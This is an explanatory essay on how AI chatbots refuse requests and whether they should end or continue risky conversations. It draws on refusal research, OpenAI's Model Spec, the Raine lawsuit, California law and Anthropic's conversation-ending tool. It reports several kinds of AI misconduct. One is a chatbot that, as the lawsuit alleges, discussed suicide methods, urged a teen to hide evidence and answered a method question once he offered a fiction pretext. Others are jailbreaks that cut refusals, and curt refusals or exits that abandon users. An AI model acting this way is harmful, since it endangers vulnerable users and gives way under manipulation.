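# Declining a Request Without Ending the Relationship: How AI Assistants Refuse

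## What it means to refuse a request but not the person

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chat programs that run on large language models, which have learned from huge amounts of text to reply to whatever a person types. Their developers train them to turn down some requests, including those for weapon instructions, sexual material involving children and methods of suicide. A refusal is a reply that does not do what the person asked, because of a rule or a judgement about harm.

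Researchers have mostly studied whether assistants refuse the right requests. Ni and Yang (2025) point out in *Even GPT Can Reject Me* that researchers have rarely studied how assistants refuse. The manner probably matters most when the person asking is in trouble. Ni and Yang cite an OpenAI estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is about a million people out of 700 million weekly users. Hardly anyone thinks an assistant should give these users a method of suicide, but people disagree about whether it should keep talking to them after it refuses.

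### Two choices, four combinations

An assistant that receives a risky request must decide whether to do the task and, separately, whether to continue the exchange. The two decisions are easy to confuse because a curt human refusal settles both at once. But a doctor who declines to write a prescription and books the patient in for next week has declined only the task.

| | The exchange stays open | The exchange ends |
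|---|---|---|
| **The assistant does the task** | Ordinary help: it drafts the letter and waits for the next message | It drafts the letter, then closes the thread |
| **The assistant declines the task** | It says no to the request and goes on talking with the person | It says no and closes the thread, or closes the thread without a word |

Counselling also distinguishes between limiting a patient and abandoning them. Ni and Yang note that professional ethics treats it as abandonment when a therapist suddenly stops treatment with no transition. A clinician who restricts a patient in a crisis to keep them physically safe has not abandoned them, as long as the relationship continues. Ni and Yang's sample wording for chatbots includes a line that expresses this difference: "These limits are about how I'm designed, not about you."

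Language models do sometimes behave as the top right cell describes. In *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025) gave models a way to leave a conversation and counted leaving separately from refusing. They had three openly available models continue real conversations from two public collections of chat logs. Depending on the model and the method of leaving, the models left without refusing in 0 to 13% of conversations. That range is probably too high. The models were continuing transcripts written by other models, which by the researchers' own estimate can inflate the rate of leaving up to fourfold. For some methods, they could only estimate how often models left without refusing, by multiplying the rate of leaving by the rate of not refusing. Still, some of the cases are hard to read as refusals. In one, a user correctly pointed out a mistake, and the model acknowledged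 it and chose to leave.

A model's rates of refusing requests and leaving conversations can move in opposite directions, which is better evidence that the two choices are separate. In two models, jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, lowered refusals and tended to raise departures. With some jailbreaks, the estimated rate of leaving without refusing reached 34%, compared with 0 to 2% normally. Across a large set of models, how often a model refused did not help predict how often it left. Training a model to refuse well therefore does not by itself determine when it leaves.

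OpenAI's published rules deal mostly with the bottom row. The October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, includes sample replies (OpenAI, 2025). When a user asks how to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim, replying only "Sorry, I can't help with that" counts as a violation. The reply is acceptable if the assistant also offers to help with appealing the insurer's decision or approaching the hospital's billing department. When a user asks about painless ways to die, the sample reply declines, gives a crisis line and offers to listen. Although the Model Spec generally favours staying engaged with the user, the approved reply to someone who wants to multiply a dangerous pathogen is only "Sorry, I can't help with that", on the ground that a hard refusal suits malicious intent.

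OpenAI has since replaced that version with one reorganised around five values, which it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026). The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the two versions similar in philosophy and practice, so the older examples are probably still a fair guide to what the company wants.

### How an exchange ends without anyone saying so

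The plainest way to end a conversation is to close the thread, so that the person can reread it but not add to it. Some companies give the model a tool for this, and others leave it to automatic systems. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) summarises a post of 30 October 2026 in which OpenAI said that ChatGPT would become able to end a chat automatically when the conversation shows signs that someone is fixating on violence. The company may pause the account after several such endings. In the post, OpenAI did not define the warning signs or say how many chats it had ended.

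Barring an account goes further than ending one conversation, since it shuts off all the others too. Even then, the user can be referred to outside help. When ChatGPT detects an attempt to find child sexual abuse material, OpenAI now shows a warning, removes the conversation and pauses access for 24 hours while keeping specialist support available, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Repeated violations can lead to a closed account or a report to the authorities.

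An assistant can also end a conversation while the user is still able to type. It can answer every message with the same canned line until the person gives up, or it can use a referral to close the conversation. Ni and Yang give "If you are in crisis, please call 988" (the US crisis line) as a typical scripted reply. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 users and mental health professionals and interviewed 16 of them. One of the professionals said that a crisis number on its own can feel as though the AI "is hanging up".

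An assistant's voice can also change when it refuses. After an hour of warm, specific conversation, it switches to boilerplate, and the person concludes that whoever they were talking to has gone. One user in the same study preferred blunt refusals to gentle redirection because with a blunt one she at least knew what had happened.

These quieter endings are hard to count. A closed thread or a barred account is easy to find in a company's records. But when an assistant gives a canned line, uses a referral to sign off, or changes its voice, the records look as if the conversation carried on. If the person then stops writing, no one can tell from the log whether they felt dismissed or had got what they needed.

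### How a language model comes to refuse

Most refusals are trained behaviour. After its first round of training, a language model can continue almost any text, and it will continue a harmful request much as it continues a harmless one. Developers then train it further on examples of good replies. They also score many of its own replies, using human raters or a second model called a reward model, and adjust it towards the replies that scored well. The result is a learned tendency that varies with the wording of the request and differs considerably between models. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent the same 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, which answered between 8% and 38% of them in full or in part. Among the refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason and 23% gave no reason, though three older models gave none most of the time (GPT-4o in 92% of its refusals). About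 55% offered help with something else, and 39% supplied a safer substitute. "Bare refusal" usually means a refusal with no reason, no alternative and no offer to continue. Li and colleagues use the term for any refusal without a reason, so their 23% is an upper limit on bare refusals in the stricter sense.

Other refusals come from outside the model. Many products run classifiers, separate programs that score each message for signs of a forbidden subject. When the score passes a threshold, the software can block the reply or replace it with a fixed message, whatever the model would have written. In 2% of the cases that Li and colleagues collected, a safety filter blocked the request and returned only an error, which they describe as in some ways "a maximally bare refusal". Companies also have product rules about warnings, pauses and bans. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026)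 says that the Spec covers the model and not the whole product, which also includes monitoring and policy enforcement. These layers can conflict. In the 2025 Spec, the preferred reply to "I want to shoot someone" suggests talking to somebody trusted and offers further help, and a simple refusal is rated slightly worse. Under the product rule of October 2026, the thread may be closed if a person keeps writing such things.

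### One request, five replies

Suppose a person has taken an opioid painkiller for a bad back for two years. Their doctor has stopped the prescription, and they ask an assistant how to buy the same pills without one.

The task itself is not in much doubt. The 2025 Spec has the assistant refuse when a user shows an intention to break the law, and allows it to add neutral facts about the consequences or to suggest alternatives, without shaming the person for asking. That leaves plenty of room. The assistant might reply in any of these ways:

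- Exit: "I can't continue this conversation." The thread closes. The person can open a new chat, search the web or ask around. They cannot explain that the last pills run out on Friday.

- Bare refusal: "I can't help with that." The person can still type. They may rephrase the question, invent a cover story or give up, and nothing in the reply suggests that a different question would go better.

- Handover: "I can't help you buy medication. Please speak to your doctor or a pharmacist, or call an addiction helpline. They are the right people for this." The person now has somewhere to go, provided they can face the doctor who has just said no. They have no particular reason to write back.

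- Refusal that stays: "I won't help you buy these without a prescription. Losing them while you're still in pain sounds hard, though. What did your doctor say about stopping, and how have you been since? I can help you work out what to ask for at the next appointment, or how to get a second opinion." The person can answer the question, take up one of the offers, or argue.

- Partial answer: "I won't point you to sellers. In general, pills sold outside a pharmacy are often fakes, and some contain fentanyl, an opioid so strong that a single pill can kill. Stopping suddenly can also bring on withdrawal, which a doctor can treat." The person knows more about the danger and still has no supplier. They might hold off, or they might buy anyway and be more careful.

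These categories overlap more than their labels suggest. An assistant can refuse a request, suggest a pharmacist, and keep talking with the person. The referral becomes a handover when the outside help is meant to replace the conversation. A single reply can also give a partial answer and continue the conversation, because how much information to give and whether to keep talking are separate decisions. If people like a reply that includes both fentanyl warnings and a friendly question, nobody can tell which of the two they liked.

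Researchers also classify such replies differently. Tang and colleagues count a reply that redirects the person to another topic as a refusal. Li and colleagues use "partial compliance" only for replies that deliver a recognisable part of what the person asked for, so they would probably class the warning about fake pills as a refusal that offers a substitute. Refusal rates from different studies are therefore not directly comparable.

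### What the two sides disagree about

The argument depends largely on what the person with the bad back does next. If they return to the assistant with another problem, they may be truthful about how much they are taking, or they may have learned to leave it out. A clinician told Tang and colleagues that this happens between people too, since some clients say they will tell her nothing more after she has to act on their suicidal plans. The person may also turn to a riskier source, such as a dealer, a forum or a more permissive chatbot. One user in the study switched from ChatGPT to Gemini after being refused, though this does not show that people switch to something worse. Staying with the assistant could also do harm if the person comes to depend on it, or if a long sympathetic conversation gradually weakens its refusal.

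Some argue that an assistant cannot judge a person's state well enough to be trusted with a dangerous conversation, so it should refuse, direct the person to human help and end the conversation. Others think that abandoning the person is itself harmful and loses the chance to steer them towards something safer, so the assistant should decline the task but keep talking.

The clinicians whom Tang and colleagues interviewed generally leaned towards handing the person over, though they acknowledged that this can feel like abandonment. Ni and Yang argue for staying with the person, based on counselling theory and a few user reports, but they have not tested the idea. Neither team tracked what people did after a refusal.

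## The case for refusing and handing over to a human

The most detailed argument for ending a dangerous conversation comes from a lawsuit. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. In the *First Amended Complaint*, dated 22 October 2025, their lawyers at Edelson PC blame his death partly on a written rule that ChatGPT should not leave conversations like his.

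According to the complaint, which presents only one side's allegations, ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with Adam over several months, sometimes adding a crisis line, and kept talking after he described his suicide attempts. When he wrote that he wanted someone to find evidence of his plans and stop him, it urged him to hide the evidence and added, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." The lawyers object to the chatbot's sympathetic manner as well as the information it gave. They argue that an always-available chatbot replaced people who could have intervened, and that a reasonable system would have suggested help, alerted the authorities and ended the discussion.

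The plaintiffs ask the court to make OpenAI end conversations automatically when methods of suicide or self-harm come up, and refuse questions about methods in a way no user can get around. They also want the company to notify parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts, and to submit to quarterly audits by an independent monitor. Elsewhere they ask for automatic termination over any "self-harm content", a much wider trigger. That rule could end a conversation with someone who mentions having hurt themselves years ago but has not asked about a method.

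### How OpenAI's rules changed

Edelson PC says OpenAI had a safe rule and dismantled it in two steps to keep users engaged. The documents support part of that account.

The complaint reproduces a page from OpenAI's behaviour guidelines that applied from July 2022 to May 2024. For inappropriate content, the assistant should give "a refusal such as 'I can't answer that'". Such content includes self-harm, defined as material that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" it. The lawyers read this as a ban on any discussion of suicide and describe the refusals as hard stops, which goes further than the page does. A person who writes that they want to die has not asked for material promoting self-harm, and the page has no instruction for that case. For the requests it does cover, the page calls only for a refusal and has no instruction to end the conversation, so the user could type again afterwards.

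On 8 May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, the model Adam used, OpenAI replaced these guidelines with the first Model Spec. As the complaint quotes it, the assistant should let users "feel heard and understood", encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources where they apply. The assistant also "should not change or quit the conversation". Here the lawyers are right that something important changed, because the assistant was now instructed to stay in the conversation.

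The revision of 12 February 2025 strengthened "should not" to "should never". OpenAI did move suicide and self-harm from the list of disallowed content to a section headed "Take extra care in risky situations", which is the lawyers' main charge against the revision. But the early 2025 text of OpenAI's *Model Spec* contradicts a further claim in *News Alert* (2025), a press notice about the amended complaint, that OpenAI had downgraded its ban on encouraging self-harm so that ChatGPT could help with a suicide as long as death was not happening at that moment. The same section has a separate rule that the assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm", and OpenAI marks a reply that lists common methods as a violation.

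The ban also outranks the instruction to stay. OpenAI gives each rule in the Spec a level of authority. In that version, the ban had platform authority, so neither developers nor users could override it. The advice containing "never change or quit the conversation" had only user authority, so both could override it. At least in the 2025 text, this is the reverse of the order Edelson PC describes, with engagement as the primary directive and the ban as an afterthought. If ChatGPT did what the complaint alleges in March and April 2025, it was breaking OpenAI's written rules.

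The lawyers also point to timing. *News Alert* reports that the share of Adam's chats containing self-harm language rose from 1.6% in January 2025 to 17% in April, and attributes the rise to the February revision. But if Adam's condition was getting worse, the share would have risen the same way under any rule. The instruction not to quit was also in place before he started using the app.

OpenAI revised its *Model Spec* (2025) on 27 October 2025, five days after the date on the amended complaint, and kept the line about never quitting. The revision extended the early 2025 self-harm rule to people who state no intention but whose situation suggests danger. In its example, a user who has lost their job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy a rope, and a reply that sympathises and then names some shops counts as a violation. A section called "Respect real-world ties" also rules out replies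 that encourage a user to rely on the assistant instead of friends, which is close to what the Raines say happened to their son. Two months later, OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) added principles for users aged 13 to 17. The assistant should steer them towards trusted people offline, and towards emergency services when the danger is imminent. By the end of 2025, OpenAI was asking for more referral and more caution, but it still told the assistant to stay in the conversation. OpenAI reorganised the whole *Model Spec* in October 2026, so the 2025 wording may no longer be current.

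### Can an assistant keep talking without making things worse?

Edelson PC calls ChatGPT's rules on self-harm "an unresolvable contradiction". ChatGPT had to keep engaging on the subject and could not change it, yet it was supposed to avoid reinforcing the idea of self-harm. The firm assumes that engagement itself reinforces the idea. If attention, empathy and gentle questions draw a suicidal person further in, an assistant that must provide them cannot also obey the ban on reinforcement.

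This argument fails logically because a single reply can satisfy both rules. The assistant can decline to discuss methods and ask what has happened today. OpenAI also seems to have had a fairly narrow idea of what counts as changing the conversation. One of the violations in its early 2025 text is a reply saying that the assistant doesn't feel comfortable with the topic and would like to talk about something else. Turning from the method to the person does not brush them off in this way.

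The argument is much better as a prediction about how a trained model will behave. A model can easily keep a conversation going by asking one more sympathetic question. It is harder to judge whether a sympathetic sentence comforts someone or endorses their wish to die, because that depends on the person and on everything said before. A model trained to do both will probably learn the easier one more reliably, and its mistakes will add up over hundreds of messages. The lawyers find a recurring pattern in the logs, in which ChatGPT acknowledges the feeling, reassures Adam and then continues the conversation. Each step resembles something a counsellor might do, but the lawyers say the pattern produced an appalling reply, which assured Adam that he did not owe his parents his survival.

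They see a further contradiction in the instruction to assume that users mean well and not to ask about their intentions. The Spec's ban on such questions is narrower than they suggest, since it appears in the section on illegal activity and concerns questions asked to decide whether to refuse. But the weakness they describe is real, because users can lie to an assistant that weighs their intentions. In one exchange in the complaint, ChatGPT at first resists a question about a method, then answers it once Adam says he is creating a fictional character. An assistant that refuses regardless of the stated purpose avoids this problem, but it also refuses novelists. Anyone who has read those logs will probably accept that tradeoff for questions about methods, while people who write or teach about suicide may not.

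### Why a machine should hand over

The main premise of the case for handing over is that a chatbot cannot tell how much danger a person is in. It can read what the person types, but it cannot visit, call a relative or check on them the next morning. Edelson PC reports that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The same software gave his last photograph, which showed his preparations, a risk score of 0%.

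These figures also create a difficulty for the lawyers, because automatic termination would have to rely on the same kind of software. Their best answer is that handing over takes less skill than continuing. To continue safely, an assistant has to judge correctly at every turn. To hand over, it needs only one well-founded suspicion, and each of the 23 high-confidence flags would have been a chance to act. But a low threshold would also close many conversations with people who were in no danger, and the complaint gives no estimate of how many.

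On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The complaint cites OpenAI's own test results, in which GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm instructions with single prompts and 73.5% in conversations of several turns, though the two tests may have differed in more than length. Still, ending a conversation limits how far the safeguards can weaken, at least until the person starts a new one.

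Handing over may also be more honest about what the machine is. In September 2025 a group of clinicians asked OpenAI to have ChatGPT tell suicidal users that it is not human, that it cannot give the support they need, and that they should contact someone they trust or call 988. But in its early 2025 text, OpenAI had marked a rather similar reply as a violation. That reply begins "I am not a therapist, but I encourage you to find one" and then gives a crisis line.

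Finally, an outsider can audit a firm rule. A monitor can count from the logs how often a conversation continued after someone asked about a method, but cannot count in the same way whether users felt heard. An easy test can still give false comfort, as GPT-4o's perfect score on single prompts shows, and logs of correctly closed conversations would not record what those users did next.

The lawyers argue that OpenAI could do all this because it already does so for copyright. They write that ChatGPT refuses requests for protected text and stops the conversation, but their examples show only refusals. In one, ChatGPT declines to make an image and adds, "Let me know if there's something else I can assist you with!" The examples are evidence that OpenAI can enforce a firm refusal, but not that it can end conversations. Better evidence of that came a year later, when the company announced that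 ChatGPT would automatically end some chats with people fixated on violence.

### OpenAI's reply and the state of the case

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In a court filing of 25 November 2025, reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company wrote that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts and other risk factors that began several years before he used it.

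The history of risk bears on who is legally responsible, but it does less to defend the design, since people with such a history are the ones a safeguard has to work for. OpenAI can cite the hundred referrals as evidence that the assistant kept pointing to outside help, while the Raines can cite them as evidence that a referral does little when the conversation simply resumes after it. Neither reading settles whether handing over would have worked. If a boy passes over a crisis line a hundred times, closing the chat might finally get him to talk to his mother, or it might leave him alone at four in the morning.

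No trial had tested these arguments by the summer of 2026. At the end of January a San Francisco judge grouped the Raines' suit with others against OpenAI so that one court could manage them; Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) puts the number at 13. In August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), Judge Ethan Schulman appointed four lead counsel and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, who were by then also suing Microsoft. On 16 October 2026 Tech Justice Law, a legal group that represents some of the families, announced three new suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

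### What California requires

California already requires referral for some chatbots. Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025 and in effect since 1 January 2026, covers "companion chatbots", which give human-like responses and can meet a person's social needs over repeated conversations. The law exempts bots that only do customer service and some similar products. Whether it covers a general assistant depends on how courts read the definition of a companion chatbot.

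An operator may not let a companion chatbot engage with users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notification that refers users to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line, when they express suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The operator must publish details of the protocol on its website. From July 2027 it must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, including how many referrals it issued. At least every three hours, it must remind users it knows to be minors that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

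The law does not require the operator to end a conversation. Its ban on letting a chatbot engage applies only to operators without a protocol, so an operator that has one can comply by showing the crisis line and continuing the conversation. The duty to prevent suicide content does give operators a reason to refuse some requests, and an operator could choose to include termination in its protocol. But the legislature went no further than referral, and the Raines are asking a court for considerably more.

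### Assistants that do end conversations

Microsoft tried automatic endings in 2023 with Bing Chat, the chatbot in its search engine. According to Ensign and colleagues, a classifier could close the conversation, and the model also had instructions to leave, including that in a confrontation with the user "you must stop responding and end the conversation". Users complained that this happened too often. Ensign and colleagues think the likely reason is that Microsoft mainly used the feature to avoid controversial output. If so, the endings protected the company, and users who had done nothing dangerous lost their conversations. Auren, a later app for personal growth, lets its model block a user for a period the model chooses. Permanent blocks are also possible and tend to follow abuse or serious breaches of the terms.

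In August 2025 Anthropic announced that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, could end conversations in its consumer chat products. Its main reason was the models' possible welfare. The company is very unsure whether Claude has any moral status, but in tests the model had shown what looked like distress when users kept demanding harmful content, and had tended to end such conversations when it could. Claude may end a conversation only as a last resort, after several attempts at redirection have failed, or when the user asks it to. The user can't send more messages in that thread afterward, but can immediately start a new chat or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

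Anthropic also directs Claude not to end a conversation when the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The instructions that Ensign and colleagues quote are broader and cover any potential suicide or mental health crisis. The Raines want almost the reverse, a rule that would make ending the conversation mandatory in that situation. Both policies depend on recognising a person in danger. If the software misses the signs, a risky conversation continues under the Raines' rule, while Anthropic's could allow Claude to end the conversation with someone in crisis.

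Anthropic kept the ability after those two models. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how its models should behave. The document lists the ability among the steps the company has taken for their welfare, and mentions both the chat app and the programming tool Claude Code.

Anthropic leaves the decision to the model within these limits, so it matters when models choose to leave. Ensign and colleagues gave models three ways to leave a conversation: calling a tool, writing a set phrase, or answering a temporary message that asked whether they wanted to leave. On real conversations, three small and mid-sized open models left between 0.28% and 32% of the time, depending on the model and the method. Using other models' transcripts inflated these rates, and the direct question produced false departures, which the researchers estimated at 22%. After correcting for both,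 they got a range of 0.06% to 7%.

One possible cause of the inflation is that many of the transcripts came from GPT-4, which often gave the same refusal, "Sorry, but I can't assist with that." Other models frequently left when that sentence was already in the conversation. The researchers do not know why, and the effect also appeared with more varied transcripts. Still, one bare refusal might make a later exit more likely.

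Ensign and colleagues examined 8,319 conversations that one model had left. The model left some because of harmful requests or abuse, but it left others because of disgusting subjects, role-play, or a user who insisted on being the assistant. The last three reasons have little to do with protecting anyone, so a model's own inclination to leave is a poor guide to which users need a human.

Firmer refusals would not by themselves lead a model to end more conversations, because how often a model refuses does not predict how often it ends them. OpenAI could add every hard-coded refusal the Raines ask for and still have an assistant that never ends a conversation.

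## The case for declining and staying

The argument for staying draws on the medical duty of nonabandonment. A doctor who accepts this duty commits to caring about a patient and looking for solutions with them for as long as the illness lasts. The commitment is to a person over time, so it doesn't determine whether the doctor should agree to any one request. A doctor can refuse a third course of antibiotics or an operation that won't help, but is still responsible for what happens next.

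A doctor can refuse even a dying patient's request for help to die and still care for them. Some US states allow doctors to prescribe a lethal drug in this situation, but doctors may decline. The patient may be angry, but a doctor who objects can say so plainly, keep treating the pain, ask what has become unbearable since the last visit, and keep coming back.

In *Professional Organizations’ Position Statements on Physician-Assisted Suicide*, two American physicians, Quill and Cassel (2003), complained that medical organisations opposed to legalising the practice gave their members too little guidance on patients with intractable suffering who are prepared to die. They agreed that the dying need better palliative care, but thought the organisations understated how much suffering such care fails to relieve. An organisation can be clear about what to refuse and still leave people unsure what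 to do afterwards. OpenAI's 2022 guidelines left a similar gap for the person who simply writes that they want to die.

### When a doctor may leave

Nonabandonment has limits. In American medicine, a doctor may generally end the relationship after giving the patient notice and time to find someone else, but not during an emergency. *Right to Medical Treatment in Emergencies* (2006) explains that Congress acted in 1986 against hospitals that turned away people who could not pay. Hospitals that take part in Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, must at least screen and stabilise anyone who comes in for emergency care.

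A patient's conduct is one accepted reason for a doctor to leave. MDedge's *Terminating the Doctor-Patient Relationship* describes two court cases about dialysis, a treatment that keeps people with kidney failure alive. In one, the court found the patient's behaviour "knowing and intentional" and declined to make her doctor solely responsible for her welfare. In the other, a patient had missed sessions and threatened to kill his kidney specialist, and the court held that forcing the specialist to treat him would amount to involuntary servitude.

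Anthropic now has a comparable rule about abuse. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) reports that the company's usage policy has barred "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards Claude since 12 November 2026, and that the company enforces this with the existing tool for ending conversations. Ordinary frustration and dark fiction are still allowed. The exception for people at risk still applies, so on this point Anthropic asks more of Claude than those courts asked of the doctors.

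The other reason is that the doctor can no longer help. The medical ethicist John Banja, quoted in *Act ethically when ending patient-physician relationship* (2012), thinks doctors can then end the relationship, and adds that many people would say they should, provided they do not abandon the patient. Supporters of handover can similarly argue that a chatbot that cannot judge how much danger a person is in lacks the skill for the job and should step aside.

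The reply is that in medicine someone else has to take over the patient's care. A doctor who transfers a patient normally sends the records on and makes sure another clinic will see them. A chatbot that gives out a phone number has done neither, and it usually can't find out whether the person called. Nonabandonment would therefore allow an assistant to refuse any task and to stop if the user is persistently abusive. Otherwise, it could withdraw from a person in trouble only once someone else had taken over.

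An obvious objection is that a chatbot is not anyone's doctor. Ni and Yang concede that talking to one is not a therapeutic alliance, because it lacks shared goals, informed consent and professional accountability. The best answer is probably that the duty falls on the company. Developers train assistants to sound warm and make them available at any hour, and some people come to rely on them. Tang and colleagues found that users experienced a refusal as a break in a relationship that the model's other behaviour had encouraged. Whether or not a chatbot can have duties, a company that encourages people to rely on it has some responsibility for how that reliance ends.

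### What users and clinicians said

Tang and colleagues provide the fullest evidence of how refusals feel to people seeking support. In August 2025, they surveyed 32 people who used language models for mental health support and 21 professionals, including therapists, psychiatrists and peer support specialists, all in the United States. They also interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals.

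Only 13 of the 32 users had experienced a refusal, so the researchers gave everyone scenarios based on news stories and Reddit posts. Respondents rated the psychological effect of each refusal from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Professionals averaged 4.07 and users 3.64, both close to the neutral midpoint. The groups were small and the standard deviations were 1.7 and 1.9, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

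Across both groups, the average was 3.49 for short-term effects and 4.07 for long-term ones. This somewhat supports the handover side, because a refusal that hurts at first might help later. But respondents were mostly guessing how a stranger would feel after days or months.

The interviews are more informative. The researchers divide a refusal into five phases, beginning with the expectations a person brings to it. One man had read newspaper articles about people talking to AI characters and came to see ChatGPT as something like a friend. When it refused to discuss a subject, he thought, "how dare you? You're my friend". A woman who manages a disability said that losing ChatGPT would not fill her social calendar and would only leave her "more alone and more sad". Users and professionals both wanted the assistant to explain its limits early. One professional compared this to telling all her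 patients that she has to act if she becomes very concerned that they will kill themselves.

In the second phase, something triggers the refusal, often through a misunderstanding. One man remarked that a single drink now made him tired, though he could manage a couple when he was young. The model replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He felt it was no longer on his side and began to wonder what would happen to the things he had told it.

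Professionals thought a clinician would have asked more before refusing. For a scenario in which a user asks where to find methamphetamine, one said she would ask, "what are you seeking from this?" The user might want the drug for a landlord who has offered to forgive the rent. Another said clinicians assess suicide risk by asking about plan, intent, means and access, and each answer raises or lowers their concern.

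This gives supporters of staying an answer to the charge that a chatbot cannot tell how much danger someone is in. The chatbot can learn part of what it needs to know by asking, which it cannot do after closing the chat. But the professional who raised the landlord example doubted that a language model could untangle such reasons even if it asked.

The third phase is the wording, where users paid attention to whether the refusal blamed them. Flat refusals made some feel ashamed. The woman with the disability preferred a message from the companion app Replika, which apologises and says it is "still learning how to talk about this topic". This is kinder, but it is misleading if the company has permanently barred the topic.

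She also proposed a "listening mode", in which the assistant would say that it is less reliable on this subject, warn that it will not answer in its usual voice, and invite the person to keep talking, even if what they say is shocking. This is about the most minimal form of staying anyone has suggested, since the assistant gives up most of its help but lets the person go on. Tang and colleagues did not test it. It might feel rather empty, but it would at least announce the change in voice, unlike the refusals she disliked, which slip boilerplate into a familiar voice.

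The fourth phase is the referral. The clinician who compared a bare crisis number to being hung up on suggested asking the person whether they would be more likely to use 988 or a crisis text line. This gives the person a choice and the assistant a reason to wait for the answer. But a better question does not remove every obstacle. The woman with the disability avoided 988 because she feared losing her privacy and thought a call could bring the police to her door. The man who had mentioned alcohol felt infantilised by the advice to see a doctor, since he already knew that he could. Tang and colleagues worry that laws such as California's SB 243 may encourage companies to use standard, legally defensible referrals.

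In the last phase, people deal with what happened. A clinician who has had to break a client's trust over a suicide plan can hope to repair the relationship in later sessions, but one clinician doubted that an AI could. Another thought an assistant could at least follow up, by giving the person a list of services and later asking which one they had called. If the person said none, the assistant could encourage them to pause and call one then. The assistant can't follow up this way if the thread has been closed.

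### What cuts the other way

The same interviews contain good evidence for handing the person over to a human professional. One clinician argued that assistants should do this by default because a person in crisis can misread any reply, even a kind one. Another said that a trained person in the room can interpret feelings and that AI cannot discern someone's mood.

Some users later accepted the refusal too. The man who had thought of ChatGPT as a friend was angry and sad when it would not talk, and said he felt he was losing a friend. Later he decided that it "did the right thing by telling me to seek assistance", and wished he had listened sooner. He also said he was lucky to live ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre. Another user also came to see the refusal as a machine trying to be safe, but said, "I still felt like nobody could help me."

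The sample is also skewed. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios came mostly from bad experiences posted online and that participants chose to take part. Someone who wasn't bothered by a refusal and rang a friend instead has little reason to write about it on Reddit. The researchers wanted to describe what refusals are like, not estimate how often they do harm.

A bigger problem with citing the study in favour of staying is that it did not compare an assistant that stayed with one that left. Its interviewees disliked blunt refusals, but some also disliked gentle ones that changed the subject and continued the conversation. The study is decent evidence that refusals can hurt, but it only weakly supports the claim that staying would hurt less.

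### A name for the harm, and a proposed remedy

In December 2025, Ni and Yang proposed the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for the psychological harm a chatbot causes when a safety rule makes it break off an emotional conversation without transition. They call it secondary because it comes from the safeguard, as a side effect comes from a treatment.

In Ni and Yang's explanation, a person confides something painful, gets a warm reply, begins to feel safe confiding, and says more. When a scripted reply then replaces the warm ones, the person takes it as rejection, possibly when they are least able to bear it, and may become less willing to ask anyone for help. Ni and Yang draw on attachment theory, which concerns the bonds people form with those they depend on, and on research into psychotherapy, where a break between therapist and client can stall progress unless they repair it.

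The proposed remedy is a "compassionate completion standard" of ten steps. The chatbot explains its limits before any trouble arises. If the person sends a risky message, the chatbot slows the conversation instead of stopping it, acknowledges the person's feelings, and explains in ordinary language that a rule applies. It then offers two to four safe options, such as a calming exercise, a message to someone the person trusts, or a plan for calling a helpline. It tries to match the person's mood throughout without sounding scripted. It also takes responsibility for the limit, helps the person prepare to contact someone, checks that the plan suits them, and invites them to come back. The chatbot makes the referral without ending the conversation.

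Some of the sample wording looks risky. When the chatbot has to explain the limit, it says "some of my safety rules might limit this topic" and asks how that feels to hear. Someone who has just asked for a method of suicide could take "might" as an invitation to negotiate. The early steps also resemble the pattern of reassurance the Raines' lawyers found in their son's chats. The important difference is that the standard is meant to put the user in touch with another person, and any test of it should measure whether that happens.

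Both ideas are conceptual proposals. Nobody has yet measured how often this harm occurs, how bad it is, or whether the ten steps reduce it. Ni and Yang describe their idea as a hypothesis and illustrate it with one anonymous post from RedNote, a Chinese social network. They call for randomised trials, which should also check whether the compassionate steps prolong dangerous conversations. Ni discloses having founded an organisation that explores human-AI interaction in mental health.

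The harm will be difficult to measure because people whose messages trigger a self-harm rule are often in distress already, and they might have felt worse an hour later whatever the chatbot did. A before-and-after comparison couldn't separate that distress from the effect of the refusal. Researchers would have to vary how the chatbot refuses while keeping everything else the same.

### What Anthropic asks of Claude

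Anthropic has adopted parts of this view. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) asks the model to act as a "transparent conscientious objector" when it declines all or part of a task. The model must be open that it is not helping, though it may keep its reasons to itself. It must not deliberately give a poor answer while implying that this is the best it can do.

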